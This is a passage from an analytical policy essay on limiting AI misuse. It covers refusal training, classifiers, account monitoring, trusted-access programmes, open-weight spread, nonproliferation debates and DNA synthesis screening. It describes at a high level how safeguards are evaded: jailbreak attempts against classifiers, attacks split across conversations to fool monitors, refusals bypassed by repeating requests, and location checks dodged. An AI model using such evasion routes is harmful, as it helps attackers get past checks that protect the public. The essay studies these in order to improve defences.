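The law leaves much of the detail to companies. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find in *Regulating AI Agents* that the European Union's AI Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, while the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act requires extensive measures against misuse.

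### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this way of offering AI its name. Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, observed that a trained model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A company can let people use the tool in limited ways without giving them the information.

Structured access needs two kinds of control. *Use controls* determine who may use the system and for what. A company can apply them by training the model to refuse some requests or by vetting customers. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from getting around the use controls by retraining the model or building their own version. GPT-3 was an early example of structured access. OpenAI let approved users reach it through a website or their own software but did not release it for download.

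Shevlane considered the alternative of publishing a model with a crucial part left out. He thought this would rarely work, because people who know enough to use a technology for good purposes usually know enough to misuse it. Publication is also permanent, while a host can withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. One objection to structured access is that it gives AI companies a great deal of power. Shevlane replied that companies could hand decisions about access to somebody else, or governments could regulate them.

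### From the account to the answer

Suppose someone opens an account with an AI company to get help growing a dangerous bacterium. The company first checks the person. AI companies don't offer their models in every country, and some ask for identification. When OpenAI verifies organisations that build software on its models, it may compare a government identity document with a selfie. Biometric Update reports that one document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, and that OpenAI has used an outside firm, Persona, to screen customers against sanctions lists.

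These checks can stop people on a sanctions list and make it harder to open many accounts. They do little against someone who has a clean record or borrows another person's access. Location checks are also easy to evade, and all five biology researchers in Anthropic's September cases had evaded them. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) gives another example, Anthropic's report that Chinese AI companies used networks of intermediary computers to hide where their queries came from.

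Next, the request reaches a model that the provider has trained to refuse dangerous requests. This stops many people who ask openly, but models differ widely in what they refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about designing proteins. Each task came in three versions, which targeted an ordinary human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and one from a tightly regulated organism or toxin. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent across the models. Three models also failed to refuse a separate set of 15 prompts that the researchers thought every model should refuse.

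Some models refused more prompts than others but were worse at telling risky prompts from benign ones. Weidener and colleagues scored the models on Youden's J, roughly the refusal rate for risky prompts minus the rate for benign ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, though six models refused more prompts overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than earlier versions and was no better at spotting the risky prompts.

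However, a high score is not clearly good. One of the "dual-use" prompts asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be the first step towards a treatment. The benchmark therefore measures how well refusals follow official lists of dangerous organisms more than whether they prevent harm. Needless refusals are also becoming more disruptive as scientists use AI agents to run long projects, because one refusal can halt all the later steps.

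### Classifiers

People have repeatedly found ways around refusal training, so providers also use classifiers to check requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The system that screens Claude's answers has two stages. As Claude writes an answer, a small program called a probe uses Claude's internal activity to score how likely the exchange is to be harmful. The probe adds almost no computation because it relies mostly on what Claude has already computed. If the score is high enough, a larger classifier examines the question and answer together, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to stop the answer. Checking the question and answer together helps because a harmful answer can look innocent on its own.

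Anthropic ran the system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. The first version, from 2025, refused 0.38 percent and increased computing by 23 percent. The new system needed about 3.5 percent as much computing as the previous generation of classifiers.

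On its own, the best probe let through about 1.4 percent of roughly 7,000 old attempts to extract dangerous information, but the people who made those attempts were not trying to beat this probe. For a harder test, Anthropic had people spend an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the complete system. They made about 198,000 attempts to find a method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. No method worked on all eight, but they found one serious flaw, meaning a method that worked on more than five of the questions and produced at least half as much detail as an unprotected model.

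Testers had found 13 such flaws in the previous generation in 695,000 attempts. At that rate they would have found about four this time, so finding only one is encouraging but could be partly luck. The testers' skill also matters. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the paid programme broke an intermediate version that had held up better against the paid testers, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

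Government testers examine these systems too. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the American and British institutes could test its systems at several stages of development, and OpenAI gave both institutes its GPT-5.4-Cyber model so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards. Rescorla judges safeguards on hosted models to be "modestly effective" and expects attackers and defenders to keep catching up with each other. That seems fair, because getting past the best classifiers now takes many hours of skilled work, which would deter most people but not a determined group.

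### Ten attacks in 100 million conversations

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when real attempts at catastrophic misuse are rare. In a hypothetical example, suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations a day, and ten of them are serious attempts to get help causing a catastrophe. A classifier that detects 95 percent of those attempts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless conversations would flag about 100,000 harmless conversations a day, along with nine or ten real attempts.

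true alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 99,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Only about one alarm in 10,500 is real. If each alarm took five minutes to review, the provider would need more than 1,000 reviewers working eight hours a day. For even half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10 million. The traffic in this example is plausible, since Rescorla cites a report that OpenAI handled more than 2 billion queries a day in 2025.

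The harm done by false alarms depends on how the provider responds to an alarm. Blocking 100,000 answers a day would disrupt one conversation in a thousand, which many people might accept in order to stop nine attempts at misuse. Closing 100,000 accounts a day, or reporting their owners to the police, would be indefensible. A provider can therefore block answers on fairly weak evidence, but it needs much stronger evidence to close an account or report someone.

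A second classifier can help. If it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, only about 100 false alarms would remain, along with nine true ones. But mistakes tend to overlap, because both classifiers may flag the same harmless question, such as one about making a vaccine. Anthropic's combination is appealing partly because it may reduce this overlap. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, so the probe and the classifier could each correct some of the other's mistakes.

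### Harmless requests for harmful ends

The calculation assumes that a good enough classifier can tell an attack from ordinary use. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it often can't. They use the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the web page or attachment, which the model never receives, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

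Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of biology. Most of the questions someone would ask while making a biological weapon are about biology in general, so a model that could never help make one would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context later. They conclude that whether an answer is safe usually depends on facts outside the model, and that most defences against misuse should be outside it too, such as filters that catch phishing emails on arrival. They accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

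Safeguards can be worth having even though no model can be safe against every misuse. If refusals and classifiers halve an attacker's chance of getting through one necessary step, they also halve the chance of completing the whole attack, as long as the attacker has no easier route. Providers can also block the questions that have few innocent uses without refusing all questions about biology.

Part of the argument is out of date. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor could say that information on making pathogens was readily available on the internet, but novices now do far better on biology problems with AI than with the internet alone. Models also have more context than they did then. An agent that runs an entire phishing campaign may handle the fake login page and the stolen passwords as well as the email. An attacker can withhold that context by giving the agent only one part of the job, but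 then has to do more of the work themselves.

### Patterns across conversations

An AI provider can see everything an account has asked for over several months, and sometimes whether other accounts belong to the same person. Narayanan and Kapoor say that reviewing an account's past activity is technically far easier than building safety into a model, because an investigator may have hundreds of requests to examine and sometimes a real attack to compare them with. They add that the risk of losing an account or being prosecuted may deter some people.

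Looking at a user's history of alarms helps distinguish attackers from harmless users. Using the earlier numbers, if each attempt has a 5 percent chance of getting past the classifier, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once, but will also set off about 19 alarms. A harmless user with 100 conversations a month and a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate would set off three or more alarms in only about one month in 6,500. Among 10 million such users, about 1,500 a month would reach three alarms by chance, few enough for a team of investigators to review them all. The method's weakness is that false alarms are not spread evenly across users, and a virologist might set off several every week.

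An attacker's best response is to split the project across conversations so that none looks suspicious. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested ways of detecting this on 336 imagined user histories, with phishing and firebombs as the two kinds of attack. When a detector judged each conversation separately, 96.2 percent of its alarms were correct, but it caught only 44.6 percent of the attacks. Their system, Magnet, caught 75 percent. It relies on experts to list the components each attack requires. Magnet records which of these a user has obtained across all conversations and flags the user once they have enough of them.

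About 95 percent of Magnet's alarms were correct, but only because attacks were common in the test. If half the histories in the test were attacks, Magnet wrongly flagged nearly 4 percent of the harmless ones, a rate far too high for a provider with millions of users. It also recognises only attacks that experts have broken down in advance, and it assumes an attacker uses one account. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment details or device, but have not tested this.

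Timing is another difficulty, because an alarm raised after data is stolen can't bring it back. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work and tested 17 monitoring setups on them. The monitors they propose judge what the agent does instead of what people say to it. Given one transcript of a divided-up attack and one of harmless work, these monitors would score the attack higher about 95 percent of the time. But every monitor tested was poor at giving timely warnings, which the paper defines as warnings that come after the agent's first harmful step and before the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

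Pramod and colleagues also allowed monitors to flag up to 10 percent of harmless transcripts. For the imagined provider, that would mean up to 10 million false alarms a day. They note that their results probably overestimate real safety, because real attackers can use more inventive attacks than those in a benchmark.

### Investigations and bans

Investigators can use evidence that a classifier lacks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that the company finds suspicious activity through its own detection tools and staff, partners who share intelligence, and public sources. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, if there is enough evidence, who the user is. The company then bans the accounts, uses what it learned to improve its classifiers and policies, and shares relevant findings with governments, other investigators and the public.

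A banned user may return under another name or switch to a different company's model, which is why it matters that companies share their findings. Investigation also takes time, and the group behind the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 had already broken into some targets when Anthropic detected the campaign. Investigating and banning users therefore works better against projects that take months and many conversations, as most attempts at a biological weapon would, than against someone who needs one answer.

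It is hard to say how well these measures work overall. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that developers published too little for anyone to judge their monitoring. Companies have since described many more cases in which they caught someone, but readers can't tell from those cases how many people the companies missed.

### Trusted access

Safeguards cause the most difficulty for people whose normal work resembles an attack. A security engineer may need to study malicious software, and a vaccine researcher may need to know how a virus infects cells. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for such researchers. In trusted-access programmes, the company vets users to get some of the context their requests lack, including who they are and why they are asking, and gives those it approves a less restricted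 service. This could also let investigators spend less time on alarms triggered by known experts.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, expanded in October 2026, has three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access, while organisations can also apply for Red Team Access or Specialized Access. Anthropic checks who the applicants are, what security work they do and how well they protect their accounts. It also considers whether somebody could force them to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. Anthropic and the US government together review every new organisation for the top tier.

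OpenAI's programme for security workers, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue is for everyday defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and Red is for approved organisations that carry out more advanced testing. OpenAI reduces refusals on its GPT-6.2 models only for Red customers, and requires further approval for the specialised GPT-6 Cyber model. Individuals who want Blue access must be at least 18, pass an identity check and have a physical security key, which makes a stolen password harder to use. Biometric Update reports that the identity check includes a government document and signs that the person's device is secure.

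Checks on biologists focus on their institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to prove their identity and describe research that fits their mission. They must also guard against misuse by their own staff, for example by regularly reviewing who has access, and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate family of models for biologists, with a Discovery tier for everyday science and a Research tier for more advanced work. Discovery users get an older model and stricter monitoring.

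Approved users still face limits. OpenAI prohibits trusted security users from stealing data, making or deploying malicious software, and testing systems destructively or without permission. Anthropic normally requires customers in its programme to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, although it exempts some organisations. The retained data gives investigators a record, but security companies must trust Anthropic with information about their own weaknesses.

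Vetting is much better at establishing who people are than what they intend. A check of qualifications would not have caught the trained virologist who ran Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme. An institutional check might have, if reviewers had asked why a religious sect needed a virologist. Vetting can also fail because of technical faults. OpenAI admitted to one in its identity checks, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the company does not expect vetting to prevent all misuse and uses it alongside other safeguards.

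Strict requirements may also exclude defenders who badly need help. By 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require even users in its lowest tier to sign in with methods that resist phishing and to replace simple access keys with a more secure system. A small water company with old equipment and no security team could struggle to comply. It could still use Anthropic's ordinary models to find flaws in its own software and fix known ones.

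## Why dangerous capabilities spread despite restrictions

Vetting customers and blocking answers can keep a capability from harmful users only until they can get it elsewhere. That has often happened within months. Soon after one company's model becomes good at finding flaws in software, another developer has a model nearly as good, and may publish it for anyone to use.

### How a capability gets out

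The simplest route is open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Users can then keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work and count on it staying the same. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used an open model to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos, an AI risk researcher, thinks such benefits are overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

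The developer also permanently gives up most of its safeguards. Refusal training remains in the weights, but users can often remove it easily, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. AISI's testers didn't need to remove it from the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. When the model occasionally refused a cyber task, they repeated the request a few times until it complied.

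Thieves can also take weights that a company meant to keep private. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection could transfer in a little over two hours. Training leaves many copies of a model on different chips, along with saved earlier versions, and a developer's own staff could take one far more easily than an outsider. Even if a company deleted every copy, it would struggle to prove it. Spy agencies lose secrets too. In 2017 a group published EternalBlue, a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, and Russian hackers used it in the NotPetya attack, which did about $10 billion of damage.

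A rival can copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights by collecting its answers and training another model on them, which researchers call *distillation*. In an early and legitimate case, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the ability of the model it imitated and needed 3 percent of the computing. A provider that blocks answers about weapons also keeps them out of the copy's training data. But a provider that sells help with programming also supplies examples of good programming, and much of hacking is programming.

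Finally, rivals can develop the capability themselves. They read the same research, hire from the same small group of experts and know from the leader's success that the goal is achievable. A company might also combine these routes by distilling a leading model, improving the copy with its own research and publishing the result. The first developer's caution therefore protects the public only until a less cautious developer catches up.

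### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes between two kinds of policy target, which explains much of the disagreement over what governments can do about the spread of dangerous capabilities. A policy has a *frontier target* if it concerns the most advanced models at any given time, whatever they can do, and a *fixed-capability target* if it concerns one particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any past model falls quickly. Preventing misuse is mostly about fixed capabilities, because a recipe for a deadly virus stays just as dangerous when better models appear.

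A short formula gives the time before an attacker can afford one. Suppose a capability first costs C to train and the cost falls by a factor of f each year. After t years it costs C/f^t, and an attacker with a budget of B can pay for it when that equals B. Solving for t gives

t = ln(C/B) / ln(f)

If C is $100 million and B is $10,000, the cost has to fall by a factor of 10,000. The wait depends heavily on f:

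| Yearly fall in cost (f) | Years from $100 million to $10,000 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 4.0 |
| 60 | 2.2 |

The attacker's wait grows only with the logarithm of the starting price, so a high starting price gives less protection than one might expect. If the first model cost $1 billion instead of $100 million, the attacker would wait only one more year at f = 10, or about two more at f = 3.

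Researchers disagree about f by more than a factor of ten. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the evidence. Ho's best guess was that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The estimate includes better algorithms and data but not cheaper chips. The high end of the range in the table comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which compares the models that used the least computing to reach each level of ability and finds that the amount required halves every two months.

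These figures are all uncertain, because companies often keep their training budgets secret and can train a model to do well on a test without making it much more useful. Ho also reported a criticism of one of his own earlier papers, which had assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. Correcting this might lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

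The table probably understates the wait for an attacker who has to train a model alone, because someone with $10,000 may gain much less from new methods than a large company does. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and its training data. In one comparison, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in a tiny experiment and 26 times as efficient in one that used thirty times the computing.

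### Why attackers can skip the wait

Few attackers would need to train their own model. If a developer releases the weights of one that is good enough, attackers pay only to run it, so the formula should use the budget of the richest developer willing to release weights. At f = 10, a company with $30 million could match a $100 million model in about six months.

In recent tests, open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by less than a year. The most capable open-weight model that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested for its July 2026 comparison was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. It performed like the best closed models from four months earlier on short cyber tasks, and like one from nearly seven months earlier on simulated networks. For most of 2025, open models had lagged by 6 to 10 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and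 Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2 had the cyber abilities of a model from February 2026 and the overall abilities of one from December 2025.

Other measurements are similar but less consistent. Open models trailed by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, which gives no sign that the gap is disappearing. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to the public tests, which would mean the shorter figures understate the lag.

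A lag measured on past models may not hold for future ones. AISI ran its comparison soon after Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large advances in hacking, and it did not claim that open models would repeat those advances on the same schedule. It also warned against applying its cyber results to other abilities, so a six-month delay for hacking is weak evidence of how long laboratory expertise would take to spread.

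Money is hardly an obstacle once a model's weights are public. AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model was also the weakest at this task. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of running a model to reach a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year.

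### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer that wants to publish its model's weights could try to keep the model from ever learning dangerous information, so that users have nothing to unlock. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering documents about biological threats out of the training data and training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

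The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge, and further training did not easily add it. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats, more than ten times the resistance achieved by earlier methods that modified a finished model. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool, so filtering gives little protection against an attacker who can find the right documents.

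Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking. Making a particular pathogen requires specialised facts that appear in relatively few documents, and a model without them can still be useful to most people. Hacking draws on a general understanding of how software works, which any good programming assistant also needs. A capable model can work out much of the rest, and anyone with the weights can train it further on public hacking material. Filtering looks worthwhile for biology because even a modest delay for unskilled users could matter, but nobody has shown that it stays effective in models as capable as today's best.

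### The case for nonproliferation

If a published model cannot be recalled, governments might try to stop dangerous ones from reaching the public. The fullest case for this is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They argue that threats of retaliation can restrain rival states but are less reliable against terrorists, so governments have to limit what terrorists can do. They propose three kinds of control, modelled on those for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

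Restrictions would start with advanced AI chips. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would show whether the chips were still there. A chip can also calculate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several landmarks. That is accurate enough to identify the country it is in, so a smuggled chip could shut itself down. Chips might also need regular electronic permission to keep working.

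To protect model weights, Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to restrict access to the few employees who need it, screen staff, and prepare for insiders who believe that everyone should have the technology. They do not ask companies to keep out the best spy agencies, because that could take years and would mean driving away many foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies. They consider theft by a rival superpower less dangerous than publication of the weights, which would also make them available to terrorists.

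The safeguards that AI companies apply to their own models are the remaining control. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these safeguards to the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders for known pathogens, and want governments to give AI companies reasons to adopt them.

Rival countries can cooperate to restrict dangerous weapons even when they deeply distrust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on arms control, and after the Soviet collapse the United States paid to help secure Russia's leftover weapons material. Neither country stood to gain from a terrorist getting a bomb. China has a similar interest in keeping biological weapons away from terrorists, even though its companies now publish many of the best open models.

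Their argument for focusing on chips is weaker. They cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. This shows that whoever has the most chips can usually build the best model, but the amount of computing needed for a fixed capability still falls every year.

### Toner's objection

Toner agrees with most of the reasoning behind nonproliferation. She accepts that advanced AI could make mass attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them and that one success could be catastrophic. She doesn't object to any of the three controls as part of a broader plan, only to using them to keep a fixed capability scarce indefinitely.

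She asks readers to imagine that bombs needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would intrude on more people while preventing a smaller share of the danger. With AI, a capability that took 100,000 chips to train would take only 10 after four years at f = 10, assuming the same chips and training time. A government that began by inspecting a few giant data centres would end up inspecting small businesses and university departments.

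*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) also criticizes this approach and reaches a similar conclusion by looking at supply. Nuclear controls work because a group of countries controls material that nobody else can easily obtain. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them to China, and better algorithms partly make up for having fewer chips. Export controls therefore delay the spread of AI capabilities, and governments have to decide how to use that time.

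Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, starts from similar facts but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so Barnett thinks governments would have to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous one. His plan would put all but small groups of AI chips in monitored data centres, ban training above a set amount of computing, and include international inspections. He argues that governments should preserve this option in case they need it. His concerns extend beyond misuse to other dangers, including AI systems that speed up the development of still more dangerous ones.

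Barnett's plan deals with the falling cost of training more directly than chip tracking does, but the measures it requires support Toner's prediction. As algorithms improve, governments would have to lower the training limit and monitor smaller clusters. To slow that improvement, they would also have to restrict some AI research, perhaps by interviewing researchers regularly about their work. Barnett still expects control based on computing to fail if progress continues until a single consumer chip is enough to train a dangerous model. Such control could work for a long time only if governments nearly everywhere restricted research as well as hardware.

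Chip controls are more likely to work at the frontier, as Toner acknowledges. They can limit how many organisations assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips needed to train the next frontier model, even though they can't stop someone from running a published model on eight chips. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. If controls slow the developers who would publish the next dangerous model, they also delay the people who would download it.

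### The adaptation buffer

Toner instead proposes preparing for a capability to spread. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. During the buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen society's defences, for instance by securing power grids and stockpiling protective equipment.

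She sees two ways to give defenders more time. Developers can delay wide availability by keeping new models private and waiting before publishing equivalents. Researchers can also forecast a capability earlier, so that defenders can start preparing before any model has it. If tests gave six months' warning of a new hacking ability, and open models then took six months to catch up, defenders would have a year to prepare.

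Forecasts can also be too early. Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's assessment that its models were close to doing so. The Active Site trial later found that models from mid-2025 gave novices no clear advantage in completing the core laboratory work. Responding to an early warning takes some money and attention, but most of the preparations would also be useful in a natural pandemic, and a late warning could be far more harmful.

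The greater worry is that the buffer will be too short. Four to seven months is enough to fix many software flaws, but not to replace old control equipment at thousands of waterworks or to develop and stockpile new medicines. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. Toner admits her approach might fail, especially if several new threats arrived within a few years. She still prefers it to indefinite restriction, partly because state governments, companies and individuals can contribute without waiting for a worldwide agreement.

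In practice, the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Toner reports that many people who call for nonproliferation say, when pressed, that they want a delay of a year or two and better protection against theft, both of which she supports. The two sides still disagree about what happens when the delay ends. A government can then let its controls lapse if it has been preparing, but it must extend them to more people if it has promised to keep the capability contained.

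### American restrictions in 2026

The United States began delaying some releases in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a review of new models before release. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order tells national security agencies to create a classified test of cyber abilities and a process through which developers may ask whether an unreleased model is covered. The government can then get access up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Lawfare reports that the White House cancelled its signing ceremony after technology leaders objected that it would slow American companies in their race with China.

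The order describes the review as voluntary and states that it creates no licensing requirement. But ten days later, the government applied export controls to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. The controls took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

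The government cited security concerns, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* adds that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. OpenAI also came under pressure. On 26 June it confirmed that it would initially offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

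Critics on the left and right concluded that the United States now had a de facto licensing system. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it involuntary. On the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* noted that the administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* objected that this way of governing depends on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary procedures. Keeping the test itself secret might be justified, since its questions could help attackers, but secrecy is harder to justify for the rules. Unless the rules are published, neither companies nor the public can tell whether officials are applying the same standard to everyone.

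The suspension kept two unusually capable models from potential attackers for almost three weeks, but also from every company that wanted to use them to find and fix its own flaws. Officials could suspend them only because Anthropic hosts the models and could switch them off. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in the same month, and no export order can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. The Next Web reported that the American review did not yet cover open-weight models.

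## Defences outside the AI model

An attacker who has downloaded a capable open-weight model still needs things the model can't supply. For example, they have to obtain DNA to build a virus from its genetic sequence, or find a way into a hospital's network to shut down its computers. Nobody can take the model back, but other people can make the DNA harder to buy and the network harder to enter, and prepare for the attacks that get through anyway.

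### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm from AI through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Safeguards and export controls act on the first two stages. Adaptation assumes the capability exists and has spread, and acts on the last three.

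*Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, by denying attackers something they need or threatening to punish them. *Defence* makes an attempt less likely to cause harm. *Remedy* limits the damage after the first harm. A company worried about deceptive emails could keep its employees' contact details private (avoidance), train them to recognise the emails (defence) and plant false documents among its files to mislead a thief (remedy).

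Here is how the framework might apply to two larger attacks:

| | Releasing an engineered virus | Shutting down a region's hospital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Screen DNA orders, control dangerous materials, identify and punish attackers | Watch networks for intruders, prosecute attackers across borders |
| Defend | Protect people from infection with respirators and existing vaccines | Find and patch flaws, share warnings between hospitals |
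| Remedy | Detect the outbreak early, treat the sick, develop new vaccines | Keep backup power and paper records, rehearse the recovery |

In the risk chain, avoidance and defence lower an attacker's chance of success, while remedy lowers the harm from each successful attack. Most of these measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, and some also help against natural epidemics and ordinary accidents.

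### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories usually buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. The practice began after scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002. By the mid-2000s, private organisations had written screening software for companies to use voluntarily, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

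Screening in the United States is becoming compulsory for some buyers. A White House policy issued on 5 November 2026 requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, which must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

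The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New machines will have to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. But many older machines are already in use, and the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or replace them.

The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes specialists who raise other problems. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves a loophole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy applies only in the United States, and that scientists can alter a pathogen without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford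 doubts that NIST has secure funding for so much work in so little time.

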